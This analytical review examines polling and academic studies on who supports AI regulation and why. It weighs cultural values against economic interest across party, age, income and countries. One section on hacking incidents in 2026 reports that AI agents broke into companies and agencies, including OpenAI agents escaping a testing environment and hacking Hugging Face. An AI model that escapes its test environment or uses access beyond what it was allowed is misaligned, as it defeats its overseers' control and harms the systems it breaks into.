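| Quinnipiac University, March: very concerned about AI | 49 / 28 | 35 / 39 | 44 / 32 | 39 / 38 | 40 / 31 |
| Same poll: AI will do more harm than good in my daily life | 59 / 52 | 55 / 58 | 61 / 49 | 51 / 58 | 60 / 41 |
| Same poll: government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 88 / 59 | 78 / 74 | 75 / 72 | 80 / 71 | 74 / 75 |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July: AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41 / 36 | 47 / 30 | – | – | – |
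| Same poll: government has done too little to regulate AI | 80 / 58 | 74 / 70 | – | – | – |
| AI Policy Institute, June: more concerned than excited | 61 / 52 | 41 / 73 | 65 / 47 | – | – |
| Same poll: prefer mandatory standards to no regulation | 82 / 77 | – | – | – | – |
| AP-NORC, September, from Pointer: AI is developing too fast | 76 / 54 | 70 / 60 | – | – | – |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October, from The Pulse of NH: AI is bad for society | 63 / 47 | 65 / 53 | – | – | – |
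| Same poll: government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 80 / 54 | – | – | – | – |

The age groups differ between polls. "Youngest" means under 30 except at Quinnipiac (Gen Z) and the AI Policy Institute (18 to 34). "Oldest" means baby boomers at Quinnipiac, 65 and over at Annenberg and the AI Policy Institute, 60 and over at AP-NORC, and 40 and over in the ABC poll.

Four of the five polls find young adults about as negative as older people or more so. The AI Policy Institute finds them much less negative. Its figure for voters aged 18 to 34 is 41 percent, 14 points lower than the 55 percent that Pew Research Center's *What do young people around the world think about AI?* (2026) reports for Americans of the same ages in the same month. The AI Policy Institute polled likely voters rather than all adults, and the two questions differ slightly. But Pew's comparison of panels showed that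 opt-in samples are least accurate for young adults, so the probability panels are the better guide here.

### The party gap and the AI Policy Institute

Democrats and Republicans differ much more over whether the government has done enough to regulate AI than over whether AI will be harmful. In Annenberg's summer wave, the parties were 22 points apart on regulation and 5 points apart on AI's impact on the country. The margin of error on each gap is about 7 points, based on 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans and allowing for weighting, so only the gap on regulation is statistically distinguishable from zero.

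The AI Policy Institute called partisan differences "negligible," while other polls found larger ones, mostly because the polls asked different questions. The AI Policy Institute asked voters which policy they preferred, and 82 percent of Democrats and 77 percent of Republicans chose mandatory standards over no regulation. Annenberg, Quinnipiac and ABC asked whether the government had done enough, which is partly a question about President Trump, who has resisted new rules. A Republican who wants mandatory standards and also trusts Trump can support the standards in one poll and, without contradiction, say in another that the government is doing about the right amount. In the ABC poll, 80 percent of Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement approved of how he was handling AI, while 92 percent of Democrats disapproved.

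The sponsor's choices also affect the gap between the parties. The institute favors regulation and set its standards against a weak alternative, and when almost everyone rejects one option, the parties can't differ much. But polls without an advocacy sponsor can also find a small gap. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults from July 30 to August 7, 2025, and also asked them about arguments against regulation. According to RCR Wireless News' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025), 84 percent of Republicans and 81 percent of Democrats backed government certification of AI, and 82 and 78 percent backed government audits of AI software already in use.

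The institute found larger party differences on some other items. Republicans were 11 points more favorable than Democrats to export controls on AI and 9 points more favorable to national-security testing. Democrats were 6 points more favorable to government-led safety standards and to coordinating standards with other countries. Advocates can apparently get more Republican support by presenting a rule as protection against adversaries, even if the safety test is much the same.

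Neither explanation fully accounts for AP-NORC's result. Its question about pace did not mention the government, yet 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. Pace may itself have become partisan by late September, since Trump had publicly rejected calls to slow down. However, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which reported a CBS News/YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from one week earlier, concluded that views "don't closely follow age or partisanship".

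The direction of the party gap also seems to have changed. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, but that the two were level by June 2025, at 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats. Democrats are the more negative party in every 2026 poll in the table, though these polls use different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain. Egalitarian values are unlikely to explain the change, since Democrats were presumably the more egalitarian party throughout. Elite cues are a likelier cause. After Trump returned to office in January 2025 and backed faster development, Republicans had a reason to become less worried and Democrats had a reason to become more worried.

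Values may have more to do with which dangers people see. In the ABC poll, 66 percent of Democrats and 36 percent of Republicans saw a high risk that AI would increase economic inequality. The 30-point gap is nearly twice the gap on extinction, and The Pulse of NH reports "similar majorities across income levels" on the inequality question. Opinion therefore split by party but not by income, as the cultural explanation predicts. One earlier result points the other way. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reports that in a December 2025 poll of 1,001 registered voters, more than four in ten in each party expected AI to widen the income gap over five years. Fox asked what people expected, while ABC asked about "high risk", and Republicans may be more willing to predict inequality than to call it a risk.

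### Sex, education and income

Women are more worried about AI than men in every poll here that reports the difference. In Quinnipiac's poll, 44 percent of women and 32 percent of men were very concerned, and women were 12 points more likely to expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. Yet women were only 3 points more likely to say that the government was not doing enough, which is within the margin of error, perhaps because many men who are relaxed about AI still think somebody should be checking it. The parties show the reverse pattern, differing modestly over harm and widely over regulation. Men and women may differ more on the pace of development, since Fox found women more likely than men to favor going slowly.

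People with degrees expect less harm from AI and want more regulation of it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 51 percent of people with a four-year degree expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 58 percent of those without one. But 80 percent of people with a degree and 71 percent of those without wanted the government to do more. An NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, from February 27 to March 3, 2026, also found that more educated voters were less negative about AI. The Greek Courier (2026), which reprinted the results, quoted the Republican pollster Micah Roberts as saying that economic circumstances and education were "strongly dividing attitudes".

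The income figures are the hardest to reconcile with the economic explanation. In Quinnipiac's poll, 60 percent of people in households earning under $50,000 expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, against 41 percent of those in households earning over $200,000. This large gap is what one would expect if the well-off stand to gain from AI. But dissatisfaction with regulation hardly varied with income. The shares who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI were 74, 74, 77 and 75 percent, from the lowest income group to the highest.

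The highest income bracket is probably small, so its 41 percent is imprecise. The finding that views on regulation vary little with income is harder to dismiss because it holds across all four groups. It doesn't rule out self-interest, since low earners may want the government to do more to protect them from layoffs, and high earners may want it to do more to protect them from fraud or hacking. Fox found that voters earning $50,000 or more were also more likely than those earning less to expect AI to widen the income gap (49 percent compared with 37 percent).

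### Race, religion and a study of 16 worries

This evidence is weakest on race and religion. The published tables from Quinnipiac and Annenberg do not break down the AI answers by either. The best available information on religion comes from a small study by the website Clearer Thinking, which recruited 403 US participants online in October 2025.

In *What concerns people about AI?*, by Travis M., participants rated 16 possible worries, from deepfakes and job losses to superintelligence and the suffering of AI systems, on a scale from 0 ("not at all concerned") to 4 ("extremely concerned"). People who worried about one thing tended to worry about the others. The average correlation between any two worries was 0.48, and a single underlying factor accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. The people who worry about jobs are therefore largely the same people who worry about superintelligence.

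The study then used 12 characteristics to predict each person's average worry, including age, sex, education, household income, social class, political outlook, religiosity and knowledge of AI. Together they explained 8 percent of the variation. Only being a woman and being spiritual had statistically significant effects that were more than trivial, and both effects were small. Income and political outlook had no clear effect, and neither did religiosity once the model included spirituality and the other characteristics.

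A sample of 403 is too small to reliably detect correlations much below 0.1, so income or religion could still have weak effects. Volunteers on a paid platform may also not resemble the public. The study measured concern rather than support for any policy. In the larger polls, income and party relate quite differently to concern than to policy support, so the 8 percent should not be taken as an estimate of how well demographics predict support for regulation.

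More conservative participants were less worried about inequality caused by AI (a correlation of −0.22) and about bias and discrimination (−0.16). These are the two subjects on which cultural theory would most expect egalitarians to differ from everyone else. Travis M. found no association with conservatism worth reporting for the other 14 worries, including superintelligence.

Participants worried more about society than about themselves. Before they saw the list, 55 percent expressed high concern about AI's effects on society and 35 percent about its effects on their own lives. Forty-three percent expressed more concern for society than for themselves, and only 2.4 percent did the reverse.

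### Extinction, and how much AI matters

The share of Americans who worry about catastrophe depends heavily on the question. In the ABC poll of October 2026, 33 percent saw a high risk that the growth of AI would lead to human extinction. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025) reports that 56 percent of respondents to a University of Massachusetts Amherst poll in April 2025 believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. In the AI Policy Institute survey, 84 percent of likely voters agreed that the risk of losing control of AI was serious and that Congress should make sure someone addressed it. That question was the easiest of the three to say yes to, because it combined a fear with a remedy and invited people to agree. "High risk" is also vague, since someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent could reasonably call that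 high or not.

Forty percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 percent of Republicans. Wildavsky's theory predicts a gap in this direction, but the gap could also exist simply because Republicans have heard Trump call warnings about AI a "hoax".

A third of adults saw a high risk of AI causing extinction, the smallest share for any of the five risks for which The Pulse of NH gives figures. More saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73 percent), eliminating many jobs (65), leaving people unable to make their own decisions (62) and increasing inequality (54). Safety campaigners who lead with extinction are therefore emphasizing the least common of these fears, though still one that many adults share.

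These rankings compare AI issues only with one another, so they do not measure salience. The same is true of AP-NORC's finding that about eight in ten adults think it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) adds that about as many want the government to prioritize protecting workers, and that most people in both parties agree on both goals. The AI Policy Institute came closer to measuring salience when it found that 74 percent of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue, but a prediction about politics does not show how much AI matters to the voters themselves.

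### After the hacking incidents of 2026

From July to September 2026, AI agents from major companies broke into the systems of private companies, research institutions and government agencies. Pointer reports that in July OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, an online community for sharing AI models, and that in September OpenAI dropped the planned release of a new model over safety concerns. These incidents should have changed public opinion if it responds to events.

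The polls show no clear jump in the share of Americans who think AI is advancing too quickly. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* put it at 63 percent in February 2026. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reported 71 percent from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. In late September, after the incidents, AP-NORC found 64 percent. The Pew and AP-NORC figures are only loosely comparable, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents said they were not sure, while AP-NORC's three answers add up to 99 percent. Among Pew's respondents with an opinion, 75 percent thought AI was advancing too quickly, which is above AP-NORC's 64 percent, so there is no sign of a rise.

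Answers about regulation look just as steady. Annenberg finished its summer interviews on July 19, before most of the news, and found that 80 percent of Democrats and 58 percent of Republicans thought the government had done too little. In October, ABC's figures were 80 and 54 percent. Each of these comparisons changes the pollster, the question or both, so it could miss a shift of several points, but a very large change in public opinion would still show up.

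The clearest recent increases came before the incidents. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Quinnipiac University poll respondents who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44 to 55 percent, while the share with no opinion fell from 18 to 11 percent. Some of that rise probably came from undecided people forming an opinion. Over the same period, the share expecting fewer job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent. Between Annenberg's two survey waves of 2026, views of AI's overall impact and of regulation changed little, but opposition to local data centers grew.

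The incidents may have had so little visible effect partly because most people already thought AI was moving too fast and the government was doing too little. Such news could have made those people more certain, or made AI a higher priority for them, without changing their answers. In a mid-September CBS News poll, very few people wanted AI stopped entirely. Most wanted it slowed down, and most also thought the US had to develop AI faster than China.

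### What cross-tabulations cannot show

A cross-tabulation, or table of answers by group, compares groups that differ in many ways at once. For example, AP-NORC found a 10-point difference between adults under 30 and those 60 and over, but some of it could come from party membership. Suppose, for illustration, that 60 percent of the younger group and 45 percent of the older group were Democrats and the rest were Republicans. With a party gap of 22 points, the difference in party membership alone would make the younger group about 3 points (0.15 × 22) more likely to say "too fast". Party would then account for about a third of the age gap.

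Researchers can try to isolate the effect of one trait by comparing people who are alike in others, but the result depends on which other traits they choose. In the University of Massachusetts poll, 66 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans wanted strict government regulation of AI. Eichen and colleagues report that party had no significant effect once they accounted for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. But party affiliation largely reflects ideology, so this may only mean that ideology, rather than the party label, explains the gap.

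Trends have a similar problem, because the members of an age group change. Between 2021 and 2026, the oldest of Pew's under-30s left the group and people who had been 13 to 17 in 2021 entered it, so the group could have become more worried without any individual changing her mind. Annenberg avoided this by reinterviewing 1,241 people after about four months, and found that individuals' answers changed more than the totals did. The correlation between a person's two answers about AI's impact on the country was 0.64, which is low enough that many people could have changed their views, in either direction, or answered carelessly.

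Party membership is also a poor measure of values. A Democrat may say the government has done too little about AI because she objects to inequality, distrusts Trump, dislikes technology companies or fears for her job, and her answer would be the same in each case.

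## Surveys that measure cultural values: egalitarianism, individualism and distrust of technology

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues tested the cultural explanation more directly by asking people how they think society should be ordered and then what they want done about AI. They surveyed two groups in April and May 2021. The survey platform Lucid Theorem recruited and paid the first group online, 3,524 US adults, using quotas to match the census on age, gender, ethnicity and region. The second group was 425 master's students, most of them working in computing, who had just finished a course on AI at Georgia Tech.

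The results only partly support the cultural explanation. People's values helped considerably to predict whether they wanted AI regulated, while the benefits they expected from AI barely helped. But egalitarians were more favorable to using AI than other people were, which is the opposite of what Douglas and Wildavsky's theory predicts.

### The scales and the questions

The survey measured four values with four statements each. The individualism and egalitarianism statements came from Kahan's scales. The general risk aversion statements were about caution in everyday life. The techno-skepticism statements were that new technologies are more about profits than about improving people's lives, that technology has become dangerous and unmanageable, that the respondent feels uncomfortable about new technologies, and that the respondent is worried about "where all this technology is leading".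 Respondents rated all the statements before the survey mentioned AI, so that their views of AI would not influence their answers.

They then read a short definition of AI, with examples such as blocking spam, identifying people in photos and diagnosing skin cancer. On five-point scales, they said whether AI would benefit them personally, whether it would benefit society, whether it should be used, whether it should be "carefully managed" and whether the government should regulate it. The last two questions differ because someone may want AI kept under control without wanting the government to do it.

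The survey repeated these questions for predictive policing, the automation of work, medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles, personalized content and autonomous weapons. Before each set of questions, respondents read two or three sentences describing a benefit and a worry. Members of the public answered questions on three of the six applications, and the students answered questions on all six.

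None of the questions describes a demand made by safety advocates, and respondents in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, had little reason to think of a treaty on superintelligence.

### How the model works

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues analyzed the public's answers with a *structural equation model*, a set of linked regressions estimated together.

The model first estimates each value from the four answers. No single statement measures egalitarianism perfectly, so the model treats the answers as signs of one underlying trait and gives the most weight to those that correlate most strongly with the others.

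The researchers then assume that personal characteristics and values can affect how much benefit people expect from AI, and that all of these can affect support for using, managing and regulating it. Egalitarianism could therefore raise support for regulation directly, or indirectly by changing how much people expect to gain.

Finally, the computer chooses the strength of each link, called a *path coefficient*, so that the model reproduces the correlations in the real answers as closely as possible. For regulation, the equation looks like this:

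support for regulation = a × egalitarianism + b × individualism + c × techno-skepticism + d × risk aversion + e × expected benefit to self + f × expected benefit to society + effects of age, income, job type, politics and other characteristics + error

If a were 0.2, for example, and two people matched on every other variable in the equation but one was a standard deviation more egalitarian, the model would predict that person's support for regulation to be 0.2 units higher. A standard deviation is roughly the distance from the average person to someone more egalitarian than five in six people.

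The coefficients for values and economic position are not directly comparable because their units differ. The income coefficient describes one step on a four-level scale, so the difference between the lowest and highest income groups is three times the coefficient. Political orientation has five levels, and each type of job is coded as present or absent.

A fairer way to judge how much values matter is to remove them from the model and see how much worse it does. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues did this by setting all 20 links from the four values to the five outcomes to zero and estimating the model again.

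| Outcome | Variation explained by the full model | Without the links from values |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit me | 27.4% | 13.4% |
| AI will benefit society | 26.2% | 11.0% |
| AI should be used | 47.0% | 46.1% |
| AI should be carefully managed | 23.5% | 9.0% |
| The government should regulate AI | 20.1% | 8.4% |

Adding values to the model more than doubled the share of variation in support for regulation that it explained. Adding them explained little more of the variation in support for use, because the model without values could already predict that support from expected benefit, which is related to values.

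The researchers also removed the links from expected benefit to the three kinds of support. The share of variation in support for regulation that the model explained fell only from 20.1 to 19.0 percent. If people wanted AI regulated because they expected to lose from it, expected benefit should have mattered much more. This is some of the most direct evidence against the economic explanation, although "benefit" is vague and a question about losing one's job might have tested it better.

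These comparisons are approximate, because removing some links changes the estimates of all the others. For example, when the researchers removed the links from expected benefit to support, the share of variation in expected personal benefit that the model explained doubled to 55 percent, even though its predictors were the same. Even the full model explains only a fifth of the variation in support for regulation.

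### Income, jobs and politics in the same survey

People with higher incomes or analytical jobs expected to benefit more personally from AI and were more supportive of using it. They were also more likely to want AI carefully managed and regulated. If they simply followed their self-interest, they would be less likely to want regulation, because they have the most to lose from restrictions on AI.

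Conservatives and older people were less supportive of using AI and expected less benefit from it, but they were also less supportive of government regulation.

Another surprising finding was that manual workers expected more benefit from AI's effects on work and the economy. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that many US workers think automation will affect other people's jobs more than their own.

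Nearly all of the students had analytical jobs, and they expected more personal benefit than the public did, by about one point on the five-point scale. Yet they supported government regulation almost exactly as much as the public did, and supported careful management more. They were also more egalitarian and much less individualistic, which might have offset any self-interest. But they differed from the public in too many other ways to be sure, including age, sex and nationality, and there were too few of them for the full model.

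Individualists were more supportive of using AI, as cultural theory predicts. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues conclude that public support for AI governance has more to do with political orientation and individualism than with expected benefit, and they regard the first two as signs of people's attitudes to regulation in general. They do not mention egalitarianism in this conclusion, so their study is better evidence that people who dislike government rules oppose rules for AI than that people who value equality want them.

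### Why egalitarians looked favorable to AI

Egalitarians expected more personal benefit from AI than other people did and were generally more supportive of using it, even to automate work. Among the public, they were also more supportive of autonomous weapons. By contrast, egalitarians tend to be less supportive of many other technologies.

O'Shaughnessy and colleagues suggest that egalitarians may have thought automated systems could weaken unfair hierarchies. For example, someone who believes that managers discriminate might prefer that software choose whom to interview. That hope was easier to hold in 2021, although AI developers were increasingly aware by then that automated decisions could be biased.

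The result could also come from including techno-skepticism in the model. Consider an egalitarian who distrusts AI because she thinks companies develop technology for profit. She will agree with the techno-skeptical statement about profits, so the model will count her distrust as an effect of techno-skepticism. The estimate for egalitarianism then measures only the difference between egalitarians and other people who are equally skeptical of technology. If egalitarian values make people skeptical of technology in the first place, this comparison hides the effect that Wildavsky described. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that the values may be related in this way.

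Another possibility is that some respondents agreed with everything. In two small pilot surveys, Kahan's short scales were unreliable when they mixed statements for and against each value, so the final survey used only statements in favor of individualism or egalitarianism. A respondent who clicked "agree" throughout would score as both strongly individualist and strongly egalitarian, and might well also agree that AI should be used, managed and regulated.

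There is some evidence that careless answers affected the survey of the public. Individualism and egalitarianism should be negatively correlated, and among the students they clearly were. Among the public the correlation was much weaker, but it came close to the students' once the researchers removed the least attentive respondents. Most other results changed little, which suggests that careless answers were not their main cause. Still, Cruz and colleagues found that attention checks miss many careless people on opt-in platforms.

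### Other limits of the value scales

Techno-skepticism is hardly an independent cause of worry about AI, because believing that technology has become dangerous and unmanageable is nearly the same as worrying about AI. Dake's egalitarianism scale also overlapped with the attitudes it was meant to explain. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues removed all four values at once, so their comparison does not show how much of the gain in predicting support for regulation came from techno-skepticism and how much from egalitarianism or individualism. The gain is therefore an upper limit on what the two cultural scales contribute.

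The model also estimates each value's effect separately, whereas Kahan's theory is about combinations of values. An egalitarian who thinks society should look after everyone may react to AI differently from an egalitarian who wants government to leave people alone.

The direction of cause is also still an assumption, and Lord's British experiment could not test it. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that a model with different causal links could fit the same data equally well. For example, someone who had never thought much about inequality might start to object to it after reading about the fortunes made from AI.

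### Optimism about science

*Conditional Values* (Flanders and Nungsari, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, uses a much larger set of values. It analyzes provisional World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries. The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity. Of those who answered either "good" or "bad", 57 percent said "good".

The best single predictor of whether people favored AI was whether they thought science and technology were making the world better. It was among the leading predictors in every country. Flanders and Nungsari measured how often their model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen person who favored AI than to a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. The full model was right 77 percent of the time, and this fell only to 75 percent without the question about science, because other answers,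 such as those on education and trust in experts, gave much of the same information.

They also sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values and social position, leaving out their views of AI. The share with favorable views ranged from 49 percent among "religious social traditionalists" to 62 percent among secular people with liberal views on private life and less confidence in institutions. Yet differences between the groups accounted for less than 1 percent of the variation in people's views, so someone's general outlook was a poor predictor of what they thought of AI.

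In the most secular and socially liberal group, many of whom lived in Canada and Sweden, people who were more supportive of redistribution, the economic side of egalitarianism, tended to view AI less favorably. People with more education and money tended to view it more favorably. There is therefore some evidence for both explanations among the kind of people who, in Wildavsky's account, led the opposition to nuclear power. But the finding about redistribution is tentative. The four questions used to measure support for it were only loosely related to one another, and when the researchers formed the groups in other ways, they did not always find that its effect differed between groups.

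The survey asked people what they thought of AI, not of any policy, so even a strong link between their values and their answers would not show who supports advocacy.

Other recent surveys use measures even closer to the outcome, support for AI safety advocacy. In *Trust, experience, and innovation*, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) related Americans' concern about AI to trust in science, experience with chatbots and belief in the precautionary principle, the idea that society should guard against possible harms before the evidence is complete. Someone who prefers precaution to unrestricted innovation has already taken a position on much of what safety advocates ask for.

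University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026) asked Americans for moral judgments of AI. It found that 49.5 percent disagreed that creating AI would be wrong whatever its benefits, and 46.2 percent disagreed that humanity should not have the power to create it. Only 35.6 percent agreed that, given the potential benefits, not creating AI would be irresponsible. These answers show how many people object to AI in principle, but not whether the objectors are egalitarians, religious traditionalists or something else.

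### Conservatives' distrust of AI

Like O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, Castelo and Ward (2021) found conservatives wary of AI. Their paper, *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence*, reports five studies of people's willingness to rely on AI. They started from psychological research suggesting that conservatives are more sensitive to threat and uncertainty.

In the first study, 400 people from Mechanical Turk, a website that pays for small online tasks, read about what AI could do and about the dangers of job losses and of an AI that might manipulate or hurt humans. People who were one standard deviation more conservative on social issues were about 0.13 standard deviations less comfortable with AI diagnosing disease and 0.19 less comfortable with AI driving a car. They also saw more risk in both uses, and conservatism no longer had a significant effect on comfort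 after Castelo and Ward controlled for perceived risk. Income had no detectable effect.

Conservatism on its own explained only 1 to 4 percent of the variation in comfort with AI, although Castelo and Ward call it a strong predictor. Sex was a more consistent predictor, with women about 10 points less comfortable than men on a 100-point scale, whether the question was about diagnosis, driving or AI in general.

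In the second study, which left out the warnings, 417 people rated how much they would trust AI with 27 tasks. Conservatives were slightly less trusting on tasks with serious consequences, such as flying a plane, but not on trivial ones, such as recommending music. The effect was only 0.04 standard deviations. The published analysis does not appear to account fully for each person giving 27 ratings, so the result may be less certain than it looks.

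In their third study, Castelo and Ward randomly assigned 502 people to judge either a self-driving car or a music recommender. More conservative participants saw more risk in the car but not in the recommender, which supports the idea that they are reacting to danger rather than simply disliking new technology. Random assignment shows that the task affects the reaction, but not that conservatism causes it, because conservatism cannot be randomly assigned.

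In the last two studies, researchers tried to persuade people to support AI in healthcare. In one, participants read either that AI would reduce the number of diseased people, an appeal to purity, or that it would make access to care fairer. The purity argument did not persuade conservatives, though there were only about 54 of them. Liberals who read it were less supportive than liberals who read the fairness argument. The other study recruited 200 conservatives and added appeals to tradition and patriotism. Their average support was 6.23 after the conservative argument and 6.26 after the liberal one, which suggests that appealing to people's own values does not necessarily change their minds.

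Sensitivity to threat also does not easily explain why Democrats have since become the more negative party, because a basic psychological disposition should not reverse within five years. Cues from politicians could have caused the shift, and so could a change in what people think of when they hear "AI", from self-driving cars to a few powerful companies close to the president.

### Distrusting AI and wanting rules for it

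Values can affect distrust of AI and support for regulating it in different ways. A conservative farmer might refuse to ride in a driverless car but see no reason to create a federal agency for them, because he distrusts government even more than AI. An egalitarian nurse might be glad to have AI read scans but still want the government to check that it works as well for poor patients as for rich ones. A survey like that of O'Shaughnessy and colleagues would record him as opposing both the use and regulation of AI, and her as supporting both.

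German data show a similar separation. *Understanding support for AI regulation* used a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people, which a polling firm conducted for the German government. The survey included no scales of cultural values, but it recorded which party people intended to vote for. About 94 percent of left-wing voters, 88 percent of right-wing voters and 84 percent of everyone else wanted legal requirements for AI.

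To compare predictors, the researchers calculated the share of the variation in one answer that each of the other answers could explain by itself. This share, called a Sobol index, is Var(E(Y | X)) / Var(Y). It measures how much the average of outcome Y differs across the values of predictor X, relative to the total variation in Y. The shares overlap and need not add up to 100 percent.

| Predictor | Wants legal requirements for AI | Thinks EU rules are too strict, appropriate or not strict enough | Fears AI will become uncontrollable |
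|---|---|---|---|
| Vote intention | 13.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Income | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Education | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| Fears AI will become uncontrollable | 0.4% | 87.7% | – |

People's politics helped predict whether they wanted any legal requirements, while their income hardly did. This favors the cultural explanation, if voting for left-wing parties is a fair sign of egalitarian values. But fear of losing control of AI, not politics, predicted whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were strict enough. Among people who strongly agreed that AI would become uncontrollable, 48 percent said the rules were not strict enough, compared with 14 percent of those who somewhat disagreed.

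Safety advocates want strict rules, so the question about strictness is arguably closer to their demands. In Germany, left and right looked alike on that question. But the evidence has weaknesses. Only about 23 percent of respondents had heard of the EU rules, so many were judging something they knew little about. About 90 percent wanted legal requirements of some kind, which left little disagreement to explain. The researchers also built the network so that politics could affect views of AI but not the reverse, the same assumption O'Shaughnessy and colleagues made about values.

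Vote intention was directly linked to support for legal requirements among Germans who saw AI as a risk or as both a risk and an opportunity, but not among those who saw it as an opportunity or as both. Politics may therefore matter more to people who are already worried about AI and have to decide whether government is the answer.

### The belief that the economy is rigged

The belief that the economy is rigged in favor of the elite may matter more for AI than general egalitarianism does. It rests on the egalitarian premise that the rich and powerful should not have advantages that other people lack. A surgeon can hold this belief as easily as a cashier can, and it gives both a reason to distrust AI companies even if neither fears for their own job. Flanders and Nungsari cite earlier research that links distrust of corporations to more negative attitudes to AI.

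Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* reports an online survey of 6,265 Americans on December 8–9, 2025. Sixty-four percent said that things in America are rigged for the elite and that only big corporations and the wealthy can get ahead, while 26 percent said that things are mostly fair and that people who work hard can succeed.

Blue Rose argues that voters see AI and the cost of living as a single threat, in which a rigged system is using new technology against them. Its data are consistent with this but do not test it. The firm asked about the rigged system in December and about AI between January and March 2026, in separate surveys, and the results do not show whether the same people hold both views. Belief in a rigged system is broken down by vote but not by income. Blue Rose also tests messages for Democrats, who would gain from a populist campaign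 on AI.

The breakdown by vote suggests that the belief is not the whole story.

| Answer | Overall | Harris voters | Swing voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| America is rigged for the elite | 64% | 88% | 67% | 41% |
| Help workers who lose jobs to AI, even if it limits tech profits | 58% | 67% | 56% | 50% |
| Tech companies should pay for the jobs AI eliminates and not make unlimited profits from it | 55% | 64% | 55% | 46% |
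| Would pay for worker protection with a tax on the companies that profit most from AI | 49% | 47% | 48% | 50% |
| Would pay for it with a tax on personal wealth above $50 million | 27% | 33% | 26% | 20% |

Harris and Trump voters were 47 points apart on whether America is rigged, but only 17 or 18 points apart on helping workers and limiting tech profits. They hardly differed on taxing AI companies, although respondents to that question had to choose between two taxes. Many Trump voters apparently want AI companies to pay for the damage they do, but don't accept a broader egalitarian critique of the economy. They may be applying an ordinary rule of fairness, that whoever causes a loss should compensate for it. These policies are all about jobs and profits, so support for them isn't evidence of support for safety standards or a pause.

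Individualists can also believe that the system is rigged. Someone who admires free competition may be angry that large companies win through political connections, and might want less government as a remedy. Researchers cannot identify such people from the survey question, because it combines a complaint about unfair rules with the claim that only the wealthy can get ahead.

The belief is also hard to separate from economic position. People who struggle to pay their bills have good reason to think the system is against them, and if hardship produces the belief, then the belief is partly an economic effect. But people's reports of their own finances also depend on their politics. In the same December survey, 83 percent of Harris voters and 40 percent of Trump voters said their lives had become less affordable over the past year. Differences in income and spending are unlikely to explain a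 gap that large, so a poll that used this question to measure hardship would also measure party loyalty.

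## Surveys of jobs, income and exposure to AI

Occupation is easier to establish than financial hardship, so researchers have tried to measure economic position by asking people what they do for a living and estimating how much of that work AI could do.

### How researchers score exposure

Researchers usually score an occupation's exposure by starting with a list of its tasks, such as the lists the US Department of Labor keeps for hundreds of occupations. Human raters, or sometimes a language model, judge whether AI could do each task or make it much faster. The score is the share of tasks for which they answer yes.

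An insurance clerk's job might consist of 20 tasks. AI could do 12 of them, such as reading claim forms and drafting letters, but not the other eight, such as calming angry customers. Her exposure score would be 12/20, or 60 percent. If researchers count hours instead, and the 12 tasks take up 16 of her 40 hours a week, the score would be 40 percent.

Neither figure tells us whether she will lose her job. Suppose ten such clerks work in one office and AI takes over tasks that fill 60 percent of their time. Ignoring any time they spend checking the AI's work, the number of clerks the office still needs is

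10 × (1 − 0.6) × D

where D is the new volume of claims divided by the old one. If the volume stays the same, D is 1 and the office needs only four clerks. If automation makes insurance so cheap that the volume rises to two and a half times its old level, the office needs all ten.

Her pay could also rise or fall. She now handles more claims, and each one depends on the eight tasks that AI can't do. She can bargain for a higher salary if few people do those tasks well, but her employer can find someone cheaper if almost anyone can do them.

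Large exposure figures are therefore easy to misread. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that 70 percent of UK workers have jobs with tasks that AI could perform or enhance, twice the British public's median guess of 35 percent. The estimate includes both workers AI will help and workers it will replace, and nobody yet knows how many of each there will be. Dixon (2026), a sociologist who surveyed 1,250 US workers about AI, noted that there is little solid US data on whether AI eliminates jobs, creates them or does both.

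Exposure scores have other limits as tests of self-interest. Raters judge what AI could do, not what employers use it for, and their judgments go out of date as AI improves. Everyone in an occupation gets the same score, so a trainee whose firm has stopped hiring scores the same as a partner who owns a share of the profits. Exposed jobs are also often office jobs that require education and pay well. Unless researchers hold pay and education constant, a difference in views between lawyers and cleaners, for example, may partly reflect those factors rather than exposure to AI.

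### Who wants regulation in seven countries

In December 2025 the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg surveyed 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their study, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used online panels with quotas for age, gender and education. On average, respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation at 5.28 on a seven-point scale.

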